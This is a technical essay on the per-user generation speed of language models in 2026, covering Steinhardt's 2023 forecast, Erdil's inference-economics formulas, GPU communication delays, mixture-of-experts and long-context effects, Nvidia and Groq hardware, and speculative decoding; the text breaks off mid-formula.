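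Among models on ordinary hardware, though, smaller ones offer a larger reduction in price than gain in speed. OpenAI commits to Fast mode speeds above 50 tokens per second for GPT-5.4 and above 100 for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, costs a fiftieth as much as Sol per output token in Fast mode, but its committed speed is only 25% higher. Smaller models let a company serve many more customers per machine, and companies seem to use most of that advantage to lower prices rather than increase speed.

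### How the 2023 forecast is doing

Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was 2,500 tokens per minute, or five times human thinking speed. GPT-6 Astra generates 53.7 tokens per second by default, which is about 3,200 per minute, or 6.4 times human speed. Claude Opus 5 runs at 6.3 times human speed and Claude Fable 5.1 at 7.5 times. The default tiers of these leading models have reached the median forecast about four years early. GPT-5.5 was still below it in May, at around four times human speed.

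Passing the median early is consistent with Steinhardt's forecast, which gave a 50% chance to speeds between 250 and 10,000 tokens per minute (167 per second). Default speeds in 2026 are well inside that range and would have to triple to pass its upper end. They could also fall, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, if companies release much larger models or run short of chips.

GPT-4 Turbo generated about 55 tokens per second at its launch in November 2023, almost exactly Astra's speed in autumn 2026. It slowed down afterwards, so the comparison favors the older model, but most of the increase in default speed since GPT-4's 8 tokens per second in April 2023 still came within the first seven months. Since November 2023, companies appear to have used better chips and software mainly to serve stronger models to more people.

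Companies have kept their default speeds close to Steinhardt's median, which fits his argument about diminishing practical benefits better than it fits a trend line. The argument was weaker for customers in a hurry. The Ultrafast tiers exist because some of these customers will pay for much more speed, especially when an agent has to write, test and rewrite many times in a row.

Those tiers have passed the top of Steinhardt's range, which is 20 times the speed of human thought. By his measure, GPT-6 Astra at 300 tokens per second is 36 times as fast as human thought, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 is 90 times as fast. The Fast tiers are still within his range, at about 10 times for Astra and up to 16 times for Sol.

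However, Steinhardt's range was for models run at the highest total throughput, and Ultrafast gives up throughput for speed. The cheap Batch and Flex tiers would be the closest match, but OpenAI's price list doesn't include their speeds, so Standard is the best available comparison. Steinhardt separately estimated that a company willing to sacrifice throughput could reach at least 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens per second. Sol Ultrafast's maximum is 72% of that, but OpenAI reached it with a specialized chip, and Steinhardt's estimate was based on GPUs. Astra Ultrafast, which runs on GPUs, has so far reached 29% of the estimate.

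## What limits the speed of a single copy?

A single copy's speed depends on how long each decode step takes. During each step, the GPUs that share the model read its weights, do the arithmetic and exchange results. Adding GPUs shortens the reading and arithmetic but lengthens the exchanges, so beyond a certain number, adding more slows the model down.

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates where that point lies. The simplest version of the theory gives a limit of about 235 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters, running on 26 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

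### One chip

Erdil starts with a dense model on one GPU and a prompt short enough that the KV cache hardly matters. The GPU can read weights and calculate at the same time, so the time per token is the larger of two quantities:

reading time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Batch size affects only the arithmetic, because one read of the weights serves every request in the batch.

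At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second and performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Reading the weights takes 42 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one request takes 0.14. A lone user would get 24 tokens per second while the arithmetic units sat idle more than 99% of the time. (In practice the model would not fit, since an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. The 42 milliseconds is the amount of reading that several GPUs will have to divide.)

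Setting the two times equal gives the critical batch size:

critical batch size = bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The number of parameters cancels out, so the critical batch size depends only on the chip and the number format. For an H100, it is about 300 requests. Up to that point, extra requests don't slow generation. Each user still gets 24 tokens per second, and total throughput rises to about 7,100. Beyond it, every user waits longer and the cost per token stops falling. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 does twice as many operations per second and reads half as many bytes per parameter, so the critical batch size stays the same.

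The time it takes to read a model's weights from memory sets a firm ceiling on one chip's speed. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), even the GPU-style chip with the highest memory bandwidth cannot give one user more than a few tens of tokens per second from a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 4 gigabytes, so a phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second can generate at most 19 tokens per second, which is in the range current flagship phones reach.

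When fast chips serve one user, they run well below the speed their memory bandwidth allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at a batch size of 1. Nvidia's slower L4 used about 81% of its memory bandwidth, but the H100 used only 27%, mainly because the host computer takes time to launch each small calculation on the GPU. Faster memory doesn't shorten this delay, so the delay takes up a larger share of the time per token on a faster chip. At 27%, an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights would run at about 56 tokens per second on an H100, compared with 206 at full bandwidth.

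### Adding chips

To use several GPUs for one token, an operator cuts each weight matrix into blocks and gives each GPU one block. The GPUs read and multiply their blocks at the same time, but each gets only part of the result. They have to add the parts before the next multiplication can begin. Erdil counts four such multiplications in each layer of a standard model, two for attention and two for the feedforward network that follows it. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so its GPUs have to combine results 320 times per token.

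The length of each stop depends on how many GPUs take part. If the operator cuts a matrix into a square grid of N blocks, each sum involves one row of the grid, or √N GPUs. In a ring of that size, partial sums make √N − 1 hops to collect the result and another √N − 1 to distribute it. Erdil assumes one microsecond per hop. A single hop at each of the 320 stops therefore adds 0.32 milliseconds to every token, and the full formula is:

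time per token = 2 × 0.32 ms × (√N − 1) + 42.4 ms ÷ N

This assumes the batch is no larger than the critical size, so arithmetic never takes longer than reading from memory. The cost column below is for a batch of exactly that size and gives costs as multiples of the one-GPU cost.

| GPUs | Reading weights (ms) | Communication (ms) | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second | Relative cost per token |
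|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 42.4 | 24 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 89 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 155 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 219 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 194 | 7.8 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 102 | 59 |

Differentiating the formula with respect to N and setting the result to zero gives the best number of GPUs. If R is the reading time on one GPU and H is the delay per hop summed over all stops, then:

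best number of GPUs = (R ÷ H)^(2/3)

minimum time per token = 3 × H^(2/3) × R^(1/3) − 2 × H

With R at 42.4 milliseconds and H at 0.32, the best number is 26 and the minimum time per token is 4.26 milliseconds, which gives 235 tokens per second. Even at this optimum, communication takes 62% of the time.

The exponents imply that reducing the delay per hop helps more than increasing memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth halves R and raises the maximum speed by 31%, to 308 tokens per second, while halving the delay raises it by 54%, to 362. Halving the delay also raises the best number of GPUs from 26 to 41, so each GPU has less to read. Doubling the bandwidth lowers that number to 16.

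Erdil roughly checks the weak effect of bandwidth by comparing Groq's chips with Nvidia's. Groq's chips have up to 80 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100. If speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth, they should be about 2.9 times as fast. Groq served models two to three times as fast as the quickest provider using Nvidia GPUs. The chips differ in many other ways, so the match is only suggestive.

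### How short can the delays be?

The simple formula leaves out the time needed to start each operation. Erdil's more detailed version adds 4 microseconds for launching each calculation on the GPU and 6.8 microseconds for starting each exchange with Nvidia's standard communication software. Over 320 stops, these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token. Even with infinitely fast memory and no hops, they would limit Llama 3 70B to about 290 tokens per second. With realistic memory speeds, Erdil's maximum is 152 tokens per second on 24 GPUs, although this version stores the weights in 8 bits, which halves the data to be read.

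These are fixed delays, which more network bandwidth would not remove. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's work, estimates that bandwidth starts to dominate at about 10 megabytes per exchange. A model of typical width would need a batch of around 500 requests per GPU to produce exchanges that large, far more than anyone would use for fast output. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) also concludes that delay matters more than bandwidth during decode. Engineers designed the networks between AI chips for training, which sends large messages, while decode sends small messages very often.

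*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), by a group at Nvidia, uses a similar formula but gets much higher limits. It calculates that Llama 3 70B could reach 486 tokens per second on 8 chips, about 1,200 on 32 and 2,100 on 128. It assumes three stops per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds in any group of more than 16 chips. In Erdil's simple formula, each stop on 128 GPUs takes 20.6 microseconds. Changing that to 1.5 microseconds would give about 1,200 tokens per second on 128 GPUs, so this one assumption explains most of the gap between 235 and 2,100.

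Davies and colleagues took their delays from specialized links that other engineers had demonstrated, and they left out software overhead. Their figures estimate what the hardware might allow, while Erdil's are closer to what an operator could get from H100s with standard software. OpenAI advertises a maximum of 300 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra on Blackwell GPUs, which is higher than any maximum Erdil's detailed model gives for a large model on H100s, even with speculative decoding. So commercial systems have probably passed the H100 limits, though the advertised figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from shorter delays.

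### Exchanging many copies for one fast copy

Steinhardt's estimate that a single copy could run at 125 times human speed came from a more optimistic theory. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, Steinhardt (2022) asked how finely an operator could divide the matrix multiplications if the only limits were arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth.

Each GPU's share of a matrix multiplication has three dimensions: the height and width of its block of weights, and the number of requests in the batch. The amount of arithmetic is proportional to the product of all three. The GPU also has to move the weights, inputs and outputs, and the size of each depends on only two of the dimensions. The size of the weights is proportional to the height times the width, while the sizes of the inputs and outputs are each proportional to the batch size times one side of the block.

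Suppose data movement and arithmetic initially take equally long on the GPU, and the operator then divides all three dimensions of the matrix multiplication by k. The arithmetic falls by a factor of k³, but the data by only k². Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the step takes 1/k² as long as before, and the arithmetic units are busy for 1/k of that time.

With the smaller blocks, one instance of the model needs k² times as many GPUs and serves 1/k as many requests. The same fleet therefore runs 1/k³ as many copies at k² times the speed, and total throughput falls by a factor of k. With k = 2, eight copies writing 50 tokens per second each, 400 in total, become one copy writing 200. With k = 5, 125 copies become one copy 25 times as fast. Steinhardt applied this 25-fold speedup to his median estimate of five times human speed and got 125 times human speed.

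Under Steinhardt's formula, an operator could keep quadrupling speed for each doubling of cost, but the formula ignores memory and network delays of 1 to 2 microseconds per multiplication. Steinhardt warned that these delays would eventually stop the speedup and might grow as k increased.

His figures for A100 GPUs show that the delays limit the speedup even when k is small. One multiplication takes about 1.2 microseconds at full efficiency, or 3 at a more realistic 40%, and the delay adds about 1.5, for a total of 4.5. Setting k to 2 cuts the 3 microseconds to 0.75 but leaves the delay unchanged, so the step becomes twice as fast instead of four times. At k = 5 it is 2.8 times as fast instead of 25, and because the delay remains, no value of k can make it more than three times as fast.

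Erdil's theory is even less favorable, because the delay grows as GPUs are added. Using k² times as many GPUs makes each row of the grid k times as long, so there are about k times as many hops, while the reading time shrinks. Eventually the extra hops add more time than the faster reading saves. In 2023, Steinhardt forecast that spreading GPT-3 over more A100s would make it 30 times faster than on one eight-GPU machine. Erdil's simple formula gives a maximum gain of 2.8 times, from 44 tokens per second to 124.

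Measurements on Google's chips also show smaller gains than the tiling argument predicts. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, compared low-latency and high-throughput setups for Google's PaLM models. With the 540-billion-parameter model, the low-latency setup was 3.3 times as fast and used 2.4 times as much chip time per token. The tiling argument predicts 5.9 times the speed for that increase in chip time. With the 62-billion-parameter model, the low-latency setup was 7 times as fast, compared with a predicted 21, and used 4.6 times as much chip time per token. Part of each gain came from the number format, because the low-latency setups also stored the weights in 8 bits instead of 16. Still, in both cases speed rose by a larger factor than chip time per token.

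### An error in the GPU comparison

The 2023 forecast includes a table showing how suitable different Nvidia GPUs are for tiling. Its last column divides the cube of memory bandwidth by the square of arithmetic speed. This ratio is proportional to the number of multiplications per second at full efficiency. It falls from 87 million for the larger A100 to 7.2 million for the H100, a 12-fold drop in two years.

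Most of that drop comes from mixing number formats. Steinhardt lists the H100 at 2,000 trillion operations per second, which is its speed with 8-bit numbers, while his A100 figure of 312 trillion is for 16-bit numbers. Erdil gives the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,000 trillion. Because the formula squares arithmetic speed, using the 16-bit speed raises the H100's figure fourfold to 29 million and reduces the drop from the A100 to threefold. The formula also assumes two bytes per number, so using an 8-bit speed accounts for the faster arithmetic but not the smaller amount of data.

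Another entry may distort the table in the opposite direction. Steinhardt lists the P100, from 2016, at about 84 trillion operations per second, but *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of study notes, gives 21.2 trillion for 16-bit numbers. With that value, the P100's figure would be about 830 million instead of 53 million, and the decline since 2016 would be steeper than the table shows. The notes make the same mistake with the H100, so they are not a strong source. This column matters less than it appears to, because communication delay stops tiling long before a GPU reaches these rates.

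### Larger models

Erdil's minimum time also gives a rule for how speed changes with model size. For a large model the last term of the formula is small, and what remains is:

minimum time ≈ 3 × (layers × 4 × time per hop)^(2/3) × (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth)^(1/3)

If a model gained parameters but no layers, time per token would grow as the cube root of the parameter count. But larger models usually also have more layers, and each layer adds four stops. Erdil assumes that the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the parameter count, which is roughly true of one well-known family of dense models. Under that assumption, the extra layers raise the exponent from 1/3 to 1/2, so a model with four times as many parameters takes twice as long per token and runs at half the speed.

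The best evidence for the square-root rule comes from PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Erdil reads their minimum times per token off a chart by Pope and colleagues as 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. Starting from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The fit is very close between the smallest and largest models but less close between adjacent sizes, with an exponent of 0.58 between the first two and 0.42 between the last two. Pope and colleagues had already estimated an approximate square-root relationship from the same chart, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

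Erdil also tested the rule on commercial services in 2024. The fastest provider using Nvidia GPUs ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second. From that speed, the rule predicts 135 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion. Erdil found both predictions consistent with the leading providers' speeds; the fastest service for Llama 3 70B reached about 150.

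This success is partly luck, since Erdil says the effects missing from the simple theory seem to roughly cancel out. The theory also does not always give a square root. It puts the maximum speed at 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 234 for Llama 3 70B, a fourfold difference where the square-root rule predicts threefold. The difference is larger because Meta increased the number of layers from 32 to 80, while the rule assumes that layers grow only with the fourth root of the parameter count.

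A model's shape can therefore matter as much as its size. Doubling the number of layers doubles both the parameters and the time per token. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples the parameters but raises the time per token by only 59%. Someone who knows a future model's parameter count but not its depth can use the rule only for a rough estimate.

The exponent of 0.6 in the Pythia measurements is close to the square-root rule's 0.5, but it comes from the fixed overheads of a single GPU. The square-root rule applies when an operator gives each model its best number of GPUs, which is 26 for Llama 3 70B, 42 for GPT-3 and 79 for the largest PaLM. Erdil's simple formula gives a maximum of 56 tokens per second for GPT-4 on 173 H100s, assuming a design that industry analysts reported in 2023. McKinney had measured 8 tokens per second through OpenAI's API.

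### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, so it might seem that it should write as fast as a dense model the size of its active part. For a single request this is nearly true, because the machine reads only the experts that the request needs. In a batch, however, different requests need different experts. If each token picks its experts at random, the share of experts the machine has to read in a step is:

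share read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^(batch size)

where s is the total number of experts divided by the number active for one token. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so s is 32. One request needs 3% of the experts. Ten requests need 27%, and 100 need 96%. At commercial batch sizes the machine reads almost the whole model for every step.

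Each expert then serves only a small part of the batch, so the operator needs far more requests to keep the arithmetic units busy. *token economics* (2026) puts the number needed at about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters, which is about 5,400 requests per decode step for DeepSeek-V3. This rule leaves out KV caches, which push the number higher.

Different experts are usually on different GPUs, and in every layer each token's data must travel to its experts and back. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculated this limit for their own company's model in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. They assumed that each device holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Over a 50-gigabyte-per-second network, sending the data out and back takes 121 microseconds. Their system alternates between two half-batches, which doubles the time per layer, and the model has 61 layers. The total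 is 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens per second.

With the 900-gigabyte-per-second links inside Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues stress that this figure is purely theoretical. It includes only the time to transfer the data, not the fixed delay of each exchange. If each exchange also took Erdil's 6.8 microseconds to start, two exchanges in each of 61 layers would add 0.8 milliseconds per token, and the limit would fall to about 600 tokens per second.

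When a model is split by experts instead of by splitting every matrix, adding GPUs requires little extra communication, because each token's data goes only to the experts it uses. For one request at a time with speculative decoding, Erdil's detailed model predicts a maximum of 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 and 189 for Llama 3 70B, which has about a tenth as many parameters. Davies and colleagues instead count all of a model's weights in every step. They get only 52 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 on eight chips, compared with 86 for a dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

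### Long contexts

Long contexts add to the reading time because each request has its own KV cache. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes for every token of context. At 100,000 tokens of context, the machine must read 36 gigabytes of cache for each request to produce each new token. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, so with more than about seven such requests in a batch, the caches take longer to read than the weights.

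A larger batch can't reduce the cost of reading the caches. Erdil calculates that at $2 per GPU-hour, this reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. The arithmetic units are mostly idle while the caches are read, because each byte is used in only a few operations.

Designers can shrink the cache by sharing stored results between several parts of the attention mechanism or by compressing them. DeepSeek-V3 uses compression and needs only 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, according to Zhao and colleagues. Compression requires about four times as much arithmetic for attention, however, and Erdil finds that the speed of the arithmetic units can limit models of this kind at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

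Long contexts reduce the number of users a machine can serve much more than they reduce the speed of a single stream. Davies and colleagues calculate that going from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens of context lowers the maximum speed of Llama 3 70B on eight chips from 486 to 378 tokens per second. When the operator serves as many users as the machine's memory can hold, each user gets 43 tokens per second at either length. But total throughput falls from 48,000 to 1,500 tokens per second, because the machine can hold only about one thirty-second as many users.

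### Speed against cost per token

For any given speed, the operator can minimize the cost per token by choosing the best combination of batch size and number of GPUs. The curve of minimum cost against speed is flat at low speeds, then rises, slowly at first, and becomes vertical at the maximum speed.

Cost per token stops falling once the batch reaches its critical size, so a provider could discount slower output up to that point but would save nothing by slowing it further. At the fast end, the last gains in speed are expensive. In the table for Llama 3 70B, going from 4 GPUs to 8 raises speed by 74% and cost per token by 15%, while going from 16 to 26 raises speed by only 7% and cost per token by 51%.

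In the simple theory, the maximum speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest option. Erdil calls this estimate unrealistic because the theory ignores the time needed to send data between GPUs, which grows with the number of requests in the batch. To go faster, an operator also has to shrink the batch below the critical size, so fewer users share the cost of the machine. In his lecture for Dwarkesh, Pope named batch size as the main reason faster modes cost more.

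Davies and colleagues show that a small reduction in speed near the maximum can save a lot of energy. On 128 chips, slowing Llama 3 70B from 2,059 tokens per second to 1,913, or about 7%, lets the system produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. At the higher speed, a single user has the whole machine. Adding a moderate number of users makes each step only slightly longer, because the chips still spend most of the step waiting for one another and reading the weights.

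To predict where on the curve a provider will operate, Erdil assumes that the value of a token to a customer grows as a power of the speed at which it arrives. The customer then picks the speed that gives the highest value of:

(tokens per second)^α ÷ price per token

The larger the exponent α is, the more a customer will pay for speed. According to the paper's text, a value of about 3 fits market data and is used in the table of recommended setups, but the table's caption gives 4. A customer would pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed if α is 3, and up to 16 times as much if it is 4.

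The speeds in the table are between 50% and 64% of each model's maximum, whichever value the table uses. For example, Llama 3 70B runs at 107 tokens per second on 7 GPUs with 136 requests at a time, but could reach 189 on 24 GPUs with a single request.

Anthropic's first fast mode for Claude Opus cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed, so anyone who willingly paid for it had an exponent of at least roughly 2. A customer with an exponent of 3 would have been willing to pay almost 16 times as much. Only some customers chose that mode, so the typical exponent may be lower, and Erdil's table may show providers choosing higher speeds than most buyers want.

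An operator that cares only about total output can keep adding users until their caches fill the memory. Each step then takes about as long as reading the entire memory once. An H100 reads its 80 gigabytes at 3.3 terabytes per second, so a step takes about 24 milliseconds and each user gets about 42 tokens per second. The model's size doesn't affect this estimate. Davies and colleagues get 41 to 43 tokens per second for nearly all their fully loaded systems at long contexts, from Llama 3 70B to DeepSeek-V3. Leading commercial models in autumn 2026 are only slightly faster by default, at 50 to 62 tokens per second.

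## Which hardware and methods could make generation faster by 2030?

The largest hardware gains in single-stream speed come from chips that keep a model's weights in on-chip memory. At the highest speeds, adding such chips to Nvidia's newest GPUs makes each user's stream up to five times as fast, but total efficiency falls. By comparison, each new GPU generation has increased speed by about 25% at a fixed cost per token. Speculative decoding, which most large providers probably use already, can double or triple the speed. Larger models and longer contexts cancel part of these gains.

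### Faster GPUs

Newer GPUs don't always generate tokens faster for each user. When an operator serves as many users as a machine's memory can hold, each step generates one token per user and takes about as long as reading the entire memory once. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's GB200 rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs as having 13.4 terabytes of memory and 576 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A full step therefore takes 23 milliseconds, and each user gets 43 tokens per second. The later GB300 rack has the same bandwidth but 20.7 terabytes of memory. It can serve more users, but a full step takes 36 milliseconds, so each user gets only 28 tokens per second.

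Nvidia's 2026 platform, Vera Rubin, has a target memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second for each GPU, compared with 8 for each GPU in a GB200 rack, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm expected the first shipments to reach only about 20, because memory makers were struggling to meet Nvidia's requirements. In October, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that Nvidia had lowered its targets for both memory and the links between chips.

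The maximum speed of a large model grows roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so going from 8 to 20 or 22 terabytes per second would raise it by only 36 to 40% in short contexts. The gain could be much closer to the full 2.5-fold increase in bandwidth in very long contexts, where the machine spends most of each step reading KV caches.

Erdil calculated how fast three earlier GPU generations could run Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights. The maximum was 105 tokens per second on 102 V100s, 132 on 32 A100s and 152 on 24 H100s. Across a wide range of speeds, each new generation ran about 25% faster at the same cost per token and needed half as many GPUs. Two more generations at that rate would raise speed by about 56%. Erdil left open whether Blackwell would continue the trend.

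Published tests of Blackwell and Vera Rubin mostly measure total throughput, which is a poor guide to the speed of one stream. In the September 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, a Vera Rubin rack had up to 3.7 times the throughput of a GB300 rack, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. The cloud company CoreWeave measured 10 times as many tokens per megawatt on Vera Rubin as on Blackwell. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports up to 30 times the GB300's work per watt on recorded coding sessions, but SemiAnalysis had yet to review that result.

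The factor of 30 is the largest gap between the two machines' throughput at any speed per user. Calculations by Davies and colleagues showed that such gaps can become very large near the older machine's top speed, where it can serve almost no users. A new machine that is only slightly faster could therefore show a very large gain in throughput at one chosen speed.

Comparisons can also include a change in the number of GPUs. Nvidia's *Speed Demon* attributes an earlier Blackwell result to a more than threefold gain in performance per GPU and a ninefold increase in the number of linked GPUs.

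Better software can speed up machines that are already installed. Between two rounds of MLPerf, Nvidia raised the GB300 rack's throughput on Llama 3.1 405B by 50%. In the next round, new software improved results by up to 1.6 times. According to Harris, OpenAI also used its internal models to optimize the inference software behind GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast. That tier's advertised 300 tokens per second is better evidence of Blackwell's speed for one user than the throughput records are.

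### Shorter delays between chips

Reducing fixed delays may speed up generation more than increasing memory bandwidth would. In Erdil's detailed calculation, Llama 3 70B takes 6.6 milliseconds per token at its maximum speed on H100s. About 3.5 of those milliseconds are spent launching calculations and starting exchanges between GPUs. Halving these delays would raise the maximum from 152 to about 206 tokens per second. Nvidia's newer software reduces them by fusing many calculations and exchanges into a single program.

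Linking more GPUs directly also helps. Erdil took the following approximation from Nvidia's communication software:

delay per exchange = 6.8 µs + 1.2 µs × (GPUs per server − 1) + 10 µs × log₂(number of servers)

The formula counts only the GPUs and servers that take part in one exchange. Erdil approximates each count as the square root of the total. For 24 GPUs in three eight-GPU servers, the delay is about 17 microseconds. If all 24 were in one directly linked group with the same delays per hop, it would be 11.5 microseconds, about a third less.

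A 72-GPU rack is already larger than the best group size for Llama 3 70B, so a bigger rack would not make that model much faster. Mixture-of-experts models can use larger groups. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each layer, so each of 72 GPUs must hold three or four. With 256 or more GPUs, each expert could have its own.

Model designers can remove some of the exchanges. A standard layer runs attention and then the feedforward network, which takes four exchanges. Google's PaLM models ran both at the same time, which can reduce the number to two. In Erdil's simple formula, this has the same effect as halving the delay per hop, which raises the maximum for a model shaped like Llama 3 70B from 235 to 362 tokens per second. The developer has to choose this design before training.

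GPUs could also read the next layer's weights from memory while they wait for one another. Each layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 1.75 gigabytes at 16 bits, and an H100 has 50 megabytes of fast on-chip cache, so 35 H100s could together hold a whole layer. If all of the reading happened during these waits, the simple formula would give 318 tokens per second on 35 GPUs instead of 229. Erdil's model leaves this method out, and real systems would probably fit only part of the reading into the waits.

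### Nvidia's roadmap to 2028

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes the three-year plan Nvidia presented in March 2026. Rubin would arrive in 2026. Rubin Ultra would follow in 2027 with four compute dies (separate pieces of silicon) and a terabyte of memory per GPU, in a new rack called Kyber that links 144 GPUs. In 2028, the Feynman generation would stack its dies and use custom memory. Optical links would connect up to 1,152 GPUs in one group.

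Parts of this plan were soon reported to be cancelled or delayed. In June, *Probleme beim Packaging* (Schilling) reported that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version of Rubin Ultra because of problems packaging the dies together. A month later, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed a SemiAnalysis report that faults in a large circuit board had delayed Kyber. Nvidia had also abandoned a stopgap design after customers objected. The company said its roadmap was intact but did not address the reported delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

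Nvidia's public roadmap has no details for 2029 or 2030. According to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not discuss the likely successor to Feynman. A forecast for 2030 therefore has to extrapolate from earlier trends for at least those two years. Machines delivered in 2028 will probably still do much of the work in 2030, so even a one-year delay in delivering them matters.

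### Chips that hold the weights themselves

GPUs keep weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras and Groq instead put them in SRAM, memory built into the processor. SRAM is far faster to read but takes much more space per byte, so a chip can hold little of it.

Each Cerebras wafer has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, according to Er. A large model needs several wafers, so Cerebras arranges them in a pipeline, with a group of consecutive layers on each wafer. A token's data passes through the wafers in order, and the last one produces the next token.

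Er says the approach "scales smoothly with model size". This is true of memory, since a model twice as large can use twice as many wafers. But a pipeline does not make a single stream faster, because the stream uses only one wafer at a time while the others process other requests. A model with more layers still needs more steps to generate each token.

Groq's chips are much smaller. According to Nvidia, the current Groq 3 has 500 megabytes of SRAM, which it reads at 150 terabytes per second. The generation in Erdil's comparison has about 230 megabytes. Every operation takes a fixed, known time, so Groq's software can schedule all calculations and network transfers in advance. The chips then need little hardware to coordinate their work, which keeps delays short.

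Nvidia hired most of Groq's staff and now sells Groq's chips in racks of 256, called Groq 3 LPX, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026). In a test by Artificial Analysis, LPX generated 3,400 tokens per second from Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens. Nvidia says this was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. However, this model has only 31 billion parameters, so the test does not show how fast a frontier model would run.

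Kimi K2.6 is closer to frontier size. Holding its 500 gigabytes of 4-bit weights takes a very different number of units on each kind of hardware:

| Hardware | Memory for weights per unit | Units needed for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPU in a GB300 rack | 288 GB | 2 |
| GPU in a GB200 rack | 186 GB | 3 |
| H100 GPU | 80 GB | 7 |
| Cerebras wafer | 44 GB | 12 |
| Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB | 1,000 (about 4 racks) |

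At 8 bits, the same model would fill eight Groq racks. Nvidia plans to add its 4-bit format to the next Groq chip, the LP35, which was due in 2027.

KV caches need memory too. Twelve wafers hold 528 gigabytes, so Kimi's weights would leave 28 gigabytes free. That is enough for 100 requests of 8,000 tokens each, or eight of 100,000. A GB200 rack would have almost 13 terabytes left. An operator can add wafers to hold more caches, but every 44 gigabytes takes a whole wafer of silicon. This helps explain why fast services cost more and start with limited access. Er says access to Sol Ultrafast will expand as capacity grows.

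Nvidia gets around the shortage of memory by combining GPUs with Groq chips. The GPUs handle prefill and the attention part of decode, which needs the large caches, while the Groq chips do most of the remaining work. SemiAnalysis (2026) calls this splitting attention from the feedforward network. In another setup, the GPU and Groq racks keep separate caches and exchange only draft tokens for speculative decoding.

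ServeTheHome reports that adding Groq chips raises speed per user by up to five times at the fast end of the speed-throughput curve. The curves Nvidia's engineers presented in August still showed a tradeoff between speed and throughput, with total efficiency falling as more of the work moved to Groq chips, although Nvidia says the combination is designed to eliminate that tradeoff. GPUs alone remain the better choice for an operator that cares only about total output.

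### Speculative decoding

Each round of speculative decoding has five steps:

1. A small draft model writes several tokens, one after another, and records the probability it gave each of them.
2. The large model processes all the proposed tokens in one run and calculates its own probability for each.
3. The program goes through the proposals in order. It always accepts a token that the large model considers at least as likely as the draft model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the draft model's.
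4. At the first rejection, the program discards that token and everything after it. It then picks a replacement from the tokens that the large model considers more likely than the draft model did, in proportion to the difference.
5. The program adds the accepted tokens and the replacement to the text and starts again.

Suppose the draft model produces a certain word 60% of the time and the large model would produce it 30% of the time. The program accepts the draft model's choice of that word half the time, so the word appears in 30% of cases. When the program rejects it, the replacement is a word that the draft model produces less often than the large model would. The output therefore has the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

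If each proposal has the same chance α of acceptance and the draft model proposes γ tokens, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per round as:

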